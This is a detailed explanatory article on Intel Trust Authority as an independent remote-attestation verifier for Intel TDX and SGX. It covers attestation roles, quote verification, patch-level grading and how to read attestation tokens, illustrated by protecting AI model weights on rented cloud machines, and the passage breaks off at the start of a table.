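# Intel Trust Authority as an independent attestation verifier

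## What is Intel Trust Authority, and why does anyone need a verifier?

Intel Trust Authority is a hosted service that Intel runs to check whether a remote computer protects the code and data inside it. The computer sends the service a statement signed by its hardware. The service examines the statement and returns a signed report, called an attestation token, which a third party can read before deciding whether to trust the computer. Engineers call this procedure remote attestation. Many of these computers belong to cloud companies, and Intel offers the service as a check that the cloud company does not run. The service became generally available in September 2023, and Intel stopped charging for it in June 2025.

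### The problem of the rented machine

A company that has trained an AI model may want to run it on a rented machine. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are the valuable part, and the company keeps them encrypted on disk and in transit. But the processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so the decryption key has to reach the rented machine, and the weights are then in its memory unencrypted. On an ordinary virtual machine, the host can read that memory because it controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several customers. An intruder who takes over the hypervisor can read it too.

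A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose memory the host's operator and software should be unable to read or alter. Intel makes two kinds. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect an enclave, which is part of one application. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain (TD). The difference matters mostly to programmers, who must write enclave software in a specialised way, while a TD runs a standard operating system. Intel (2025) says that the processor encrypts a TD's memory and isolates the TD from the hypervisor. This is meant to remove the host from the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Cloud companies rent out TDs as confidential virtual machines (CVMs), a term that also covers machines built on other makers'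 chips.

Intel will drop SGX after its upcoming Diamond Rapids server processors and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (October 2026). It will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.

A customer who rents a TD still needs proof that it is one, because a TD and an ordinary virtual machine look the same over a network. A dishonest host could start an unprotected machine and have its software claim to be a TD. The proof has to come from something the host cannot imitate, so the hardware supplies measurements and quotes. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration, a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte of the input changes. The hardware records measurements as the TEE starts up. A quote is a statement of what those records contained and which platform the TEE runs on, signed with a key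 that Intel has vouched for.

The TEE can also put its own data into the quote. Intel's *Attestation patterns* explains that this is very often a key for "key wrapping", which means encrypting one key under another. This makes the scheme useful to the company with the model. If the quote holds a public key whose private half never leaves the TEE, the company can use it to encrypt the model's decryption key so that only the code in that TEE can decrypt it. The host passes the encrypted key to the TEE but can't read it.

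A raw quote is of little use to the company until a verifier checks it. The verifier follows the signature back to Intel, finds out whether Intel has revoked the key, compares the firmware with the latest patches, and compares the measurements with the expected ones. The company doesn't have to hire a verifier, because anyone can build one with Intel's open-source tools, the Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* lists reasons to build one: some organisations want to keep attestation decisions in-house, some run networks that cannot reach the internet, and some build distributed applications that should not depend on a single point of verification.

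The hosted service mainly saves customers work. Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud implement TDX machines differently, so a customer on both clouds would otherwise have to write and maintain two sets of checking code. Intel supplies client software that hides the differences, so the customer can apply one set of rules everywhere. The service also gives the customer an independent assessment of the machines.

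### Who does what in remote attestation

In January 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards, published a common vocabulary for attestation as RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. In it, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define a set of roles and the messages that pass between them. The document is informational, prescribes no data format or protocol, and applies to any maker's processors. Intel takes the attestation terms in its glossary from it.

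One of the document's use cases is similar to the one above. A manufacturer ships devices that contain a machine-learning model and wants to keep the model's details from attackers, who may include the customers that bought the devices. The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key to decrypt it, only after a protected environment in the device has gone through attestation. If a rented cloud machine takes the place of the device, the roles are as follows.

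| Role | Task | In the case of the model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The TD on the rented machine |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | Intel Trust Authority |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The server that holds the decryption key |
| Endorser | Vouches for the keys with which genuine hardware signs | Intel, as maker of the chip |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The model's owner for its own software, the cloud company for some of the firmware and system images |

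Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to hold several roles and several organisations to share one, and both happen here. Intel is both verifier and endorser. The customer does part of the job of writing the verifier's rules, which the IETF document assigns to a "verifier owner", and can upload an appraisal policy for Intel's service to apply. The cloud company provides some of the values used in the check, even though it is the party the customer set out to check.

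The vocabulary also separates two decisions. The verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party then appraises the verifier's result under its own rules and decides what to do. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice somebody makes about it. A token describes a machine's trustworthiness, but the key server decides whether to trust the machine. It may refuse one with a genuine token because, for example, the firmware is older than the key server's owner accepts.

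To trust a verifier, the relying party stores the verifier's public key or certificate in a list of parties whose signatures it accepts. The IETF document calls such an entry a trust anchor. Anyone who can sign with the matching private key can then get the server to release the secret. The verifier in turn holds a trust anchor for the chip's manufacturer. The model's owner therefore trusts the verifier, the verifier trusts the manufacturer, and the manufacturer vouches for the chip. A mistake or betrayal at any of those points can release the secret to the wrong machine, so it matters who the verifier is. For owners who want more assurance than a stored key provides, the IETF document suggests that the verifier first attest itself to the relying party. Intel offers an audit procedure with a similar aim, called Faithful Verification.

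### Two routes for the evidence

The same roles can exchange messages in different orders, and the IETF document names two common patterns after things people do with paper.

In the passport pattern the attester fetches the result and carries it around. A citizen brings a birth certificate to the passport office, receives a passport and shows it at the border, and the border guard never sees the birth certificate. Intel describes the corresponding steps for its service:

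1. The application in the TEE collects a quote, using Intel's client software, and sends it with a list of the policies to apply.
2. Intel Trust Authority evaluates the evidence and returns a signed token that contains the results.
3. The application forwards the token to the relying party.
4. The relying party checks the token's signature, looks at which policies matched and which did not, reads whatever other claims it cares about (a claim is one named statement in the token) and makes its decision.

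The service normally returns a token even if no policy matched, so the last step is not a formality.

In the background-check pattern, the relying party contacts the verifier itself, as an employer might call an applicant's former university. The relying party first sends the attester a nonce, which is a single-use value, and the attester returns a quote containing it. The nonce ties the quote to this challenge, so nobody can replay an old quote. The relying party then sends the quote to Intel Trust Authority, specifies the policies it wants applied, and receives the token directly.

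A passport can serve several relying parties, and the attester may keep it for reuse, so the relying party must check its age. The relying party doesn't need to contact the verifier when it makes a decision, but it must be able to check the passport's signature. In a background check, the relying party controls the request from start to finish, but it must be a customer of the service, with its own access key, and be able to reach the service each time. It also sees the evidence, which can contain details that identify the machine. Birkholz and colleagues expect the same device to use one pattern with some relying parties and the other with the rest.

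Attestation can fail because the verifier is unreachable. If a company releases keys only against a token, a restarted workload that needs a new token cannot get its key while the verifier is down. When Intel launched Trust Authority in 2023, it promised at least 99.95% availability, which would allow a little over four hours of interruption a year.

Releasing a key works the same way under both patterns. The relying party is a key management system, an online vault for cryptographic keys, and its owner sets a rule for each key about what a token must contain. Many such systems cannot read Intel's tokens. Intel notes that the customer then has to write a component that can, and perhaps also a broker that fetches keys from the vault for the workload. Customers who chose the service to avoid writing security-critical code would then still have to write a fair amount of it. In April 2024, Intel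 published a worked example in which a TD runs an encrypted AI model, and Intel's own key broker releases the decryption key only after the workload passes attestation.

### What Intel means by "independent"

If a cloud company runs the verifier itself, the customer has to trust the host to check itself. An operator wanting to read a customer's memory, or an attacker in control of both the machines and the verifier, could put the workload on an unprotected machine and issue a token attesting that it was protected. The token's signature would be valid, so the key server would release the key. If somebody else runs the verifier, the host has to produce a quote that the verifier will accept, which requires a key from inside a genuine chip.

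Anil Rao, then Intel's vice president in charge of security architecture, described the service as "separating the assessment of the infrastructure's trustworthiness from the provider of the infrastructure" in the September 2023 launch announcement, *Intel® Trust Authority Attestation Service Now in General Availability*. Intel (2022) used similar wording when it first announced the project, arguing that putting a third party in between adds objectivity. Its current product page uses the phrase "operator-independent", the most exact of Intel's descriptions. SiliconANGLE (2023), reporting on the launch, compared the arrangement to certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites.

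Microsoft and Google, which both host cloud workloads, seem content with Intel Trust Authority. Mark Russinovich, Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer, says in a testimonial published by Intel that the service gives Azure customers a choice of verifier. Google worked with Intel to connect the service to Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product for running sensitive workloads. Intel announced the connection in April 2025, while Google's side was still in private preview.

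All of these descriptions are about the verifier's independence from the company that hosts the machine, not from the company that made the chip, which for TDX and SGX is Intel. Intel also calls its service a "neutral third-party verifier", a larger claim than operator independence, and separation from the cloud company does not by itself support it. Operator independence addresses a customer's worries about the cloud company but not worries about Intel.

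"Independent" means something different again when a firm runs TDX on its own servers. The firm is then the host, and it gains little from Intel confirming that its own machine is in order. The confirmation benefits an outsider. For instance, if a hospital ran a software company's model on hospital hardware, the software company would want someone other than the hospital to verify that hardware.

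### From a paid launch to a free service

Like Trust Authority, Intel's earlier Attestation Service for SGX was a web service that Intel ran to verify its own chips. It handled quotes signed under Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a scheme that lets a chip sign as an anonymous member of a group. But it established only that the platform was valid, so customers had to check for themselves whether the right enclave was running on it.

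Intel shut down all versions of that service on 2 April 2025. Many of the products that relied on EPID were past their servicing period, and newer ones work only with DCAP, which uses more conventional signatures. Intel directed the remaining users to either verifiers built with DCAP or Intel Trust Authority.

By then the new service was well established. Intel had announced it on 11 May 2022 under the code name Project Amber, as a service for several clouds and eventually several kinds of TEE. Intel planned a customer pilot in the second half of 2022 and general availability in the first half of 2023, but the schedule slipped by a few months. According to the dates on Intel's security blog, limited availability came on 23 August 2023 and general availability, under the present name, on 20 September. At that point the service supported only SGX and TDX. Customers bought subscriptions through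 Intel or on the Azure Marketplace, where Intel advertised a 30-day trial.

Intel's release notes (2025) show that the range widened over the next two years. Attestation of NVIDIA's H100 GPU left preview in September 2024. Intel then added support for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most servers and PCs that stores and signs measurements. Support for Azure's virtual TPM came in October 2024 and for physical TPMs in November. TPM attestation can also include event logs, such as a log of files recorded as the system executes them, so a customer can check events after start-up as well as the start-up itself.

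Intel Trust Authority is also called "Intel Tiber Trust Authority", after the Tiber brand Intel used for its software and cloud services. The longer name appears in Intel's notices about the end of the old SGX service, and an Intel training course uses one name in the course title and the other in the chapter title. The current documentation has gone back to the shorter name.

In June 2025 Intel made subscriptions free.

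### Who can use it now

In June 2025 Intel made the free offer available only to customers whose TEEs ran on Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or IBM Cloud, and said it offered no support to anyone else. Intel's *Create an account* (2025), the registration instructions from that July, listed the same three providers. Only the free plan existed then, and paid support was not yet available.

Intel appears to have dropped the limit. Intel's *Create an account* (2026), dated 5 May, adds Oracle's cloud to the list, with "Other" as the choice for customers of any other provider, and no longer includes the sentence that restricted support to three clouds. Intel's current documentation describes the service as free without any such condition and lists on-premises hardware among the supported platforms. In late November 2026, an FAQ answer on Intel's product page still described the service as free on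 "select" clouds and named the original three, but that answer looks like a leftover from 2025. The registration instructions are the better guide because they are newer than the June 2025 notice and cover the actual process of opening an account. They have no separate entry for a firm with its own servers, which would presumably also pick "Other".

On-premises use was technically possible before the terms covered it. By May 2025, Intel's client software had an adapter for TDX machines on a customer's own hardware, as well as adapters for Azure and Google Cloud.

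Customers can now pay only for support. Every new account starts on the free Basic plan, which includes email support during business hours on the US west coast. The Advanced plan adds telephone support and an acknowledgement within 24 hours. The Deluxe plan provides support around the clock, with an acknowledgement within 4 to 24 hours depending on how serious the problem is. These times are for acknowledging a problem, not fixing it, which a company that cannot start its model without a token may want to consider before choosing the free plan.

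Intel announced the service as "multi-TEE" in 2022, but the only processors it fully supports are still Intel's. Intel opened a preview for SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX, in June 2024, and extended it in May 2025 to AMD machines on Azure, where attestation also involves a virtual TPM. Customers had to ask an Intel representative for access to the preview, which ran on a separate pilot system. The release notes up to November 2025 record no general release, and Intel's current list of supported technologies includes SGX, TDX, physical and virtual TPMs, and NVIDIA GPUs, but nothing from AMD.

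Intel runs the service in two regions, one for the European Union and one for the United States and the rest of the world. Each region has its own portal and its own address for requests. Customers choose a region when they register, which requires a business email address. Customers who reside in the People's Republic of China cannot use the service. A Chinese firm with TDX servers can still build a verifier with DCAP, but it cannot obtain Intel Trust Authority tokens, and a foreign partner that accepts only those tokens will have no way to check the firm's machines.

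## How does the service check a TDX or SGX quote?

To get a token for a TD, Intel's client software first requests a nonce from Intel Trust Authority. The service signs the nonce so that it can verify that it issued the nonce when the client sends it back with a quote. A matching nonce shows that the quote is fresh. This step is optional, and the sample TDX token in Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) contains only a nonce that the application created ("aaaaa"), not one from the service. Anyone receiving such a token would have to establish the quote's age in some other way.

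The client next hashes the nonce together with any data the application is passing to the relying party, such as a public key for key wrapping. It puts the hash into the report data, a 64-byte field that the TD can fill with any content. The TD then requests a local report from the TDX module, Intel software that runs in a special processor mode between the TDs and the hypervisor. The local report contains the report data, the TD's measurements and settings, and the TDX module's version numbers. The processor adds an authentication code made with a secret key. Only the same processor can check that code, so no one outside the machine can verify the report yet.

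Two SGX enclaves on the host, both signed by Intel, turn the report into a quote. The quoting enclave checks the local report and signs its contents with its own key. The provisioning certification enclave (PCE) certifies that key by signing it with the provisioning certification key (PCK), which is specific to the machine and certified by Intel. The host relays the messages and can lose or delay them, but any change it makes will invalidate a signature.

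TDX therefore depends on SGX, even for a customer who never writes an enclave. This is why Intel counts the version numbers of the SGX components and the PCE as part of a TD's trusted computing base. Once Intel drops SGX from its server processors, it will presumably need something else to sign TD quotes.

### SHA-256 or SHA-512?

Intel's documentation gives two different hash functions for the report data. A developer who picks the wrong one will produce quotes that the service cannot match to the data sent with them.

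For TDX, Intel defines the report data as a SHA-512 hash of the nonce, the "runtime data" supplied with the quote, and any further user data. The hash is 64 bytes long and fills the field exactly. In a general note on the same page, Intel says the lower 32 bytes of the field should hold a SHA-256 hash of the runtime data, but doesn't name a TEE. The note would contradict the TDX definition if it applied to an ordinary TD, so it most likely applies to SGX, where Intel describes the field only as a 64-byte buffer.

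On Azure, a TD always supplies a fixed JSON object as its runtime data, and one field of that object holds a SHA-512 hash of the nonce and user data. The object must still match the report data in the quote. Intel's note about SHA-256 comes directly after its description of the Azure case, so it probably also applies to the hash of the whole object. Most customers won't need these details, because Intel's client libraries do the hashing. Intel refers developers who write their own client to the source code of its TDX adapter.

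### The chain to Intel's root certificate

The client sends the service the quote, the nonce and the original data. The service then works back from the quote's signature to Intel:

1. The quoting enclave's public key verifies the signature on the quote.
2. The machine's PCK verifies the signature on the quoting enclave's key.
3. A certificate from Intel vouches for the PCK. One of two Intel authorities issues it, the SGX Processor CA or the SGX Platform CA.
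4. Intel's SGX root certificate vouches for both authorities.

An unbroken certificate chain shows that Intel certified this machine's key at some point. To check whether the certificate is still valid, a verifier needs fresh data, called collateral, from Intel's Provisioning Certification Service (PCS), the public source for its certificates, revocation lists and patch-level data. Intel signs the patch-level data under a separate signing certificate that chains to the same root. Customers who build their own verifier with DCAP use the same root and data.

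The PCS also supplies a description of the genuine quoting enclave. The verifier needs it because DCAP lets other organisations write and sign quoting enclaves, as Intel notes in its DCAP guide. A valid PCK signature therefore doesn't show that Intel wrote the enclave, and a malicious quoting enclave could sign a report that no TD made. Under Intel's published procedure, the verifier compares the enclave's signer, product number and security settings with the official description, then checks that the enclave's version is recent enough.

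Collateral goes out of date and has to be replaced. In Intel's published example, a file issued on 13 April 2022 is due for replacement on 13 May. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, the PCS terms do not allow production workloads to fetch new collateral for each quote, so anyone who runs a verifier has to keep a cache and refresh it.

To certify a server with more than one processor, Intel also uses the platform's root keys, the secrets from which its PCK derives. If the operator registers the server directly with Intel's registration service, Intel keeps those keys. If the operator instead sends them with a certificate request, Intel derives what it needs and discards them. The certificate's CachedKeys flag records whether Intel kept the keys. The chain assumes that a PCK stays secret, because an attacker who extracted one could sign quotes for machines that provide no protection.

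After verifying the chain, the service hashes the nonce and the data again and compares the result with the report data in the quote. For the model weights, this check stops the host from swapping in its own public key, which would make the key server encrypt the model's decryption key for the host.

### What the TDX registers measure

The quote now proves that a genuine Intel machine reported certain measurements. The table gives what each register covers, following Intel.

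| Register | Contents |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The TD's initial contents and the process of building it |
| RTMR0 | The configuration of the TD's virtual firmware |
| RTMR1 | The operating system's loader and kernel |
| RTMR2 | Applications on the operating system |
| RTMR3 | Reserved for special uses |
| MRSEAM | The TDX module |
| MRSIGNERSEAM | The signer of the TDX module |
| MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | Identifiers for the TD's configuration, its owner and the owner's own configuration |
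| MRSERVICETD | The initial contents of the migration TD, a helper that moves TDs between machines |

MRTD does not change after the TD starts. Software can add to the four runtime registers (RTMRs) but cannot overwrite them. For each addition, the TDX module hashes the old value with the new measurement and stores the result. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and their order, and malicious software that starts late cannot erase the record of its own loading.

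But a runtime register contains only the measurements that software has added to it. In Intel's sample token, RTMR3 is all zeros because nothing had used it, and the three identifiers are also all zeros. A customer who wants proof that a particular application is running has to make sure that the operating system measures the application before starting it. MRTD can't provide this proof because it covers only what the TD started with, typically the virtual firmware, which the cloud company often supplies.

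MRSIGNERSEAM is also all zeros in the sample, but here zeros are the expected value for a module that Intel signed, as the examples in Intel's PCS documentation show.

### SGX quotes

An SGX enclave gets its local report directly from the processor, with no TDX module in between, and the quoting enclave signs it. The certificate chain to Intel's root and the revocation checks are the same as for a TDX quote.

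An SGX enclave's measurements are simpler than a TD's. MRENCLAVE is a 256-bit hash of the enclave's code and initial data, the order and position of its memory pages, and the pages' security properties. MRSIGNER is a hash of the enclave author's public key. The author also assigns a product ID, to tell their enclaves apart, and a security version number (SVN), which they raise when an update fixes a security problem.

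A relying party that accepts only one MRENCLAVE value knows exactly which code is running, but it must update its rule with every release. If it instead accepts any enclave with the right signer and product ID, it doesn't have to update the rule for each release, but it is trusting the author's signing key and everything the author signs with it. It should then also require a minimum SVN, because otherwise an attacker could run an old version of the enclave with a known vulnerability, and the signer and product ID would still match.

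### How a platform gets its patch grade

A genuine machine can still have a known security hole. The hole may be in the processor's circuits, its microcode (low-level instructions that Intel can update), the system firmware or its settings, or Intel's platform software. All of these except the circuits can be patched after manufacture. When one of them needs a security fix, Intel starts what it calls a TCB recovery, in which it releases the fix, gives the new version a higher SVN, and publishes new patch-level data through the PCS.

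That data consists of a sorted list of TCB levels for each type of processor, with the newest first. Each level has a date, a status and a set of minimum SVNs. The machine's PCK certificate contains a code for its processor type, which tells the verifier which list to use. For a TD, Intel prescribes the following comparison, starting from the top of the list:

1. Compare the 16 SGX component SVNs in the machine's PCK certificate with the 16 in the level. Every one must be equal or higher.
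2. Compare the PCE's SVN in the same way.
3. Compare the TDX component SVNs in the quote with those in the level, again one by one.
4. If everything passes, read off the level's status. If anything fails, move down to the next level.

For an SGX enclave, the verifier skips step 3. A machine that matches no level at all is unsupported.

A machine does not match a level if even one of its SVNs is too low. The example list in Intel's documentation contains two levels that differ only in the PCE's SVN. The first requires at least 11 and has the status UpToDate, while the second requires at least 5 and has the status OutOfDate. A machine with a PCE SVN of 10 therefore counts as out of date even if every other component meets the newest requirements, and a machine with a PCE SVN of 4 matches no level.

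From TDX 1.5 onwards, the verifier checks the TDX module separately. The TDX component SVNs form a 16-byte array. The second byte is the module's major version, and the first is its SVN within that version. If the second byte is zero, the verifier compares all 16 bytes in step 3. If it is 1 or more, the verifier leaves the first two bytes out of step 3 and looks them up in a list for that version of the module. An outdated module is enough to make the final status out of date.

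An operator can also replace the TDX module while TDs are running on it, if the hypervisor supports this. The array in the quote describes the module present when the TD started. A token can include a second array, tdx_tee_tcb_svn2, for the current module.

The result is one of seven statuses:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has the latest security patches, and no known advisory applies. |
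| SWHardeningNeeded | The patches are current, but a vulnerability remains that only changes to the software in the enclave or TD can mitigate. |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The patches are current, but the platform needs certain hardware settings to mitigate a vulnerability. |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the above apply. |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks patches that the latest TCB recovery requires. |
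| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks patches and also needs hardware settings. |
| Revoked | Intel has revoked the platform's TCB level or its PCK certificate, and nobody should trust it. |

The June 2026 list of values for Intel Trust Authority's tokens omits "Revoked", but the PCS documentation and Intel's published token profile both include it, so a careful relying party will be prepared to receive it.

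When a platform's status is SWHardeningNeeded, the customer has to determine whether the software contains the necessary changes. No verifier can check this, because only the people who wrote the software know. UpToDate also guarantees a little less than the table suggests, because Intel lowers a platform's status only for fixes that attestation can detect. If a fix doesn't change the version numbers, a machine without it gets the same status as a machine with it.

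If the status is not UpToDate, the PCS can supply advisory IDs that help explain why. Most have the form INTEL-SA followed by five digits and refer to a public security advisory. Others begin with INTEL-DOC and concern the age of the processor. INTEL-DOC-10000 appears once Intel has stopped issuing updates to the broad market, although Intel may still sell extended servicing. INTEL-DOC-10001 means that Intel no longer assesses the processor for vulnerabilities. Under Intel's newest data, such a machine gets no positive result, so it fails a check for UpToDate no matter how well its owner has maintained it.

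### A worked example: the sample token of June 2026

Intel's sample TDX token comes from an out-of-date machine. The machine's processor code, 00806F050000, corresponds to model number 806F5. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, a table of the updates each processor family needs, lists 806F5 under Sapphire Rapids, the code name of a recent generation of Xeon server processors.

The token gives the version of the TDX module twice. The claim tdx_seamsvn has the decimal value 263. The claim tdx_tee_tcb_svn is the 16-byte array, written in hexadecimal, and starts 07 01 08. The *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft submitted to the IETF, defines tdx_seamsvn as the first two bytes of that array read as a number. The least significant byte comes first, so 07 01 becomes hexadecimal 0107, which is 1 × 256 + 7 = 263 and matches the value of tdx_seamsvn.

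The second byte, 01, is the major version. According to Intel's *PCS V3 V4 migration guide*, version 1 begins with TDX 1.5, so this module gets the separate check. The verifier compares the module's SVN, 7, with the levels listed for "TDX_01". The next byte, 08, is the version of a microcode update, which the verifier checks in step 3 with the rest of the platform. The token also contains the SGX component SVNs (08 08 02 02 04 01 00 06, then zeros) and the PCE's SVN, 11, so a reader with the matching PCS file could repeat the comparison by hand.

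The outcome was OutOfDate, with a TCB date of 14 May 2025 and six advisory IDs. Intel's guidance has an entry for each of the six on Sapphire Rapids:

| Advisory | Problem | Fix | TCB recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTEL-SA-01192 | Maximum number of virtual processors | TDX module 1.5.16 | 20 (August 2025) |
| INTEL-SA-01245 | Firmware locking | TDX module 1.5.16 | 20 (August 2025) |
| INTEL-SA-01312 | Shared resources | TDX module 1.5.16 | 20 (August 2025) |
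| INTEL-SA-01313 | Control flow in processor firmware | BIOS with new microcode | 20 (August 2025) |
| INTEL-SA-01314 | Out-of-bounds write in the TDX module | TDX module 1.5.24 | 21 (February 2026) |
| INTEL-SA-01397 | Out-of-bounds read in the TDX module | TDX module 1.5.24 | 21 (February 2026) |

These are exactly the advisories from the two recoveries that affect Sapphire Rapids. The machine seems to have met the requirements of recovery 19 but not those of the two later ones. The date fits, because Intel opened recovery 19 on 13 May 2025 and usually updates its services at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, which is already the next day in UTC, the token's time zone.

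To get an UpToDate result, the operator would have to load TDX module 1.5.24 and install a BIOS with newer microcode. A customer renting the machine can do neither, so they have to wait for the cloud company to do both. Intel concedes that cloud companies need time to patch a whole fleet, and that a status other than UpToDate is fairly common after a recovery.

The customer can't judge from the status alone how much the delay matters. Intel (2025) rates INTEL-SA-01312 as low severity, and Intel's *2025.2 IPU* (2025) rates INTEL-SA-01245 as medium, with a score of 4.1 out of 10. Intel (2026) rates INTEL-SA-01397 as high. One of the flaws it covers is a race condition (a timing error) in the TDX module that may let a hypervisor-level attacker gain extra privileges. TDX is meant to keep out such an attacker, so a relying party would have good reason to refuse this machine.

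The advisory list is useful but has not always been complete. From recovery 18 onwards, a bug in the DCAP verification library could leave out advisories about the TDX module. Intel added a workaround to the PCS data, but the list was still incomplete when only the module was out of date. Intel released a corrected library in late 2025. The status and the date were correct throughout, so for someone with an older DCAP verifier, checking the status is more reliable than rejecting certain advisory IDs.

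### Two answers for the same machine

A DCAP verifier might have rated the machine in the sample more favorably on the same day. Intel releases each new set of patch-level data first as "early" data, usually on the day it discloses the vulnerabilities, and again as "standard" data, normally 12 months later. Verifiers use the standard data unless they request the early data. The delay gives operators time to patch before their machines start to fail the check.

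Intel says that Intel Trust Authority applies each recovery to its results immediately, and the sample token supports this. Its data-set number is 21, which corresponds to the February 2026 recovery (Intel describes the data-set number as similar to its count of recoveries). In June 2026, a verifier using the default would still have received set 19, which became standard on 13 May. Set 19 does not enforce the six advisories, so the machine should not have been OutOfDate under it. Since recovery 20 became standard in August 2026, a verifier using the default would also find the machine OutOfDate, because it lacks that recovery's fixes as well.

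So a customer who moves from a default DCAP verifier to Intel Trust Authority may see unchanged machines reported as out of date. The stricter result is more informative, because a verifier using default data can rate a machine UpToDate despite vulnerabilities published up to a year earlier.

The TCB date helps a relying party decide how far behind on updates a machine may be, but Intel defines the date in two ways that do not match. In the PCS definition, which fits the sample better, the date belongs to the TCB level that the machine meets, and a machine is out of date when Intel enforces fixes for advisories published after that date. Intel's guide to patch-level rules instead defines it as the publication date of the most recent TCB recovery, which would give the sample a date in February 2026.

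### What the service establishes and what it only copies

Intel Trust Authority itself verifies that the quote comes from genuine Intel hardware with an unrevoked key and that the user data matches the quote. It also determines the platform's patch level and reports whether the TEE is in debug mode. The debug setting is part of the signed quote, so software inside the TD cannot falsify it. In debug mode the host can read the TD's memory, which a TD is meant to prevent. Intel tells relying parties to check the debug claim and never to trust a TEE in debug mode with secrets, so they should not assume that a token rules out debug mode. A token does not guarantee current patches either, since the service issued the sample token for a machine it had just graded OutOfDate.

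The service copies the measurements (MRTD, the RTMRs, MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER) from the quote into the token. The hardware's signature guarantees that the machine recorded these values, but not that they are the ones the customer expects. Either the relying party must compare them with reference values, or the service must do so under the customer's appraisal policy. The only built-in comparison checks MRTD against values published by cloud companies and reports the result in the cvm_compliance_status claim. It covers only the TD's initial contents. In the sample, the claim's value is "not_provided".

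Intel's labels do not reliably distinguish the two groups. The documentation marks a claim as "incoming" if it comes from the attester and "outgoing" if the service adds it. It correctly marks MRTD as incoming, but it also marks the TCB status as incoming, even though the service works that out from Intel's data.

An attacker could rent a fully patched TDX machine from a reputable cloud company, start a TD, and run a program that requests the model's decryption key and sends the weights elsewhere. The signature chain, revocation and nonce checks would all pass, and the token would show genuine hardware, a status of UpToDate, and debug mode off. Only the measurements would differ from those of the real workload, so a key server that didn't compare them would release the key.

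## What does a token say, and when is it not a pass?

A relying party has to check a token's contents as well as its signature, because Intel Trust Authority also issues tokens for unpatched machines and unknown workloads.

### Header, body and signature

An attestation token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common web format for signed statements. It is a string made up of a header, a body and a signature, separated by dots. The header and body contain named values that are encoded for sending over the web but not encrypted, so anyone who gets hold of a token can read it.

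The header's four claims include `typ`, which gives the token type, and `alg`, which gives the signature algorithm. By default, Intel signs with PS384, an RSA signature over a SHA-384 hash with PSS padding. A customer can ask for RS256 instead, which uses SHA-256 and an older padding scheme, to save computing time or because another system cannot read PS384. Intel also uses RS256 for tokens that pass through its adapter for Microsoft's verifier, Azure Attestation, so that applications written for Microsoft's tokens can read them. Intel always signs nonces with PS384.

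The remaining header claims concern the public key needed to check the signature. The kid claim is the key's ID, and jku is a link to a list of keys. Intel publishes its signing keys at a fixed address on the service's portal, and the jku link in a genuine token leads there.

The relying party should nevertheless ignore the link. A forger could create a key pair, write a token that describes a perfect machine, sign it, and point the link to a server that holds the matching public key. The signature would then verify for any relying party that followed the link. Intel therefore recommends downloading the keys from the known address and using kid only to pick one of them. If no key on Intel's list has that ID, the relying party should refuse the token, perhaps after downloading the list again in case Intel has just added a key. Intel's Go client has one function for downloading the keys and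 another for verifying a token.

Intel describes the key ID as a UUID, which has 32 hexadecimal digits, but the IDs in its samples are longer. The ID has 40 digits in the sample in Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024), and 96 in an older token in *EAT profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) attestation result* (Kostal, Dittakavi and colleagues, 2024). Software that reads tokens should compare the ID as plain text and assume nothing about its length.

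### Who determines what the body contains?

A valid signature shows that Intel Trust Authority issued the token and that nobody has changed it since. The signature covers the whole body, including parts Intel did not write.

| Group | Main claims | Who determines the values |
|---|---|---|
| Times and issuer | iat (issued at), nbf (not before), exp (expires), iss (issuer), jti (the token's own ID) | Intel Trust Authority |
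| Attester's condition | attester_type, attester_tcb_status, attester_tcb_date, attester_advisory_ids | Intel Trust Authority, from the quote and Intel's patch-level data |
| Attester's own data | attester_runtime_data, attester_held_data, attester_user_data | Usually the software in the TEE |
| TDX or SGX | Measurements, settings, version numbers, report data | The hardware and the software in the TEE, through the quote |
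| Verifier | verifier_nonce, verifier_instance_ids (for auditing the service) | Intel Trust Authority |
| Policy results | policy_ids_matched, policy_ids_unmatched | Intel Trust Authority, applying a customer's rules |
| Custom claims | policy_defined_claims | A customer |

The attester's own data can be up to 1 MiB, and where it appears in the token depends on its format. JSON data goes into attester_runtime_data, and binary data into attester_held_data. On Azure TDs, however, Azure fills attester_runtime_data with its own fixed object, and the application's JSON data goes into attester_user_data instead. A key server that reads a public key from one of these claims may have to read it from another when the workload moves to a different cloud.

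Custom claims need the most care. A customer can use them to rename a claim, for example to match the name a key management system looks for, or to insert any fixed value. Because Intel lets the customer choose any name, someone with an out-of-date machine could add a custom claim called attester_tcb_status with the value "UpToDate". It would appear inside policy_defined_claims, apart from the real claim, but software that searched the token by name alone might pick the wrong one.

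The token format has also changed. The older version of Intel's interface puts the TDX claims directly in the body, while the newer one groups them under "tdx". In the samples from 2023 and 2024, the issuer is "Intel Trust Authority", but in the June 2026 sample it is the portal's web address. A relying party that accepted only the old issuer value would reject every token with the new one.

### The sample token of June 2026, line by line

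Intel's sample is a composite token, which covers a TD and NVIDIA GPUs together. Intel prints only the token's body and shortens the long values. The table follows the order of the sample, with related lines grouped.

| Lines | Value | Meaning for the relying party |
|---|---|---|
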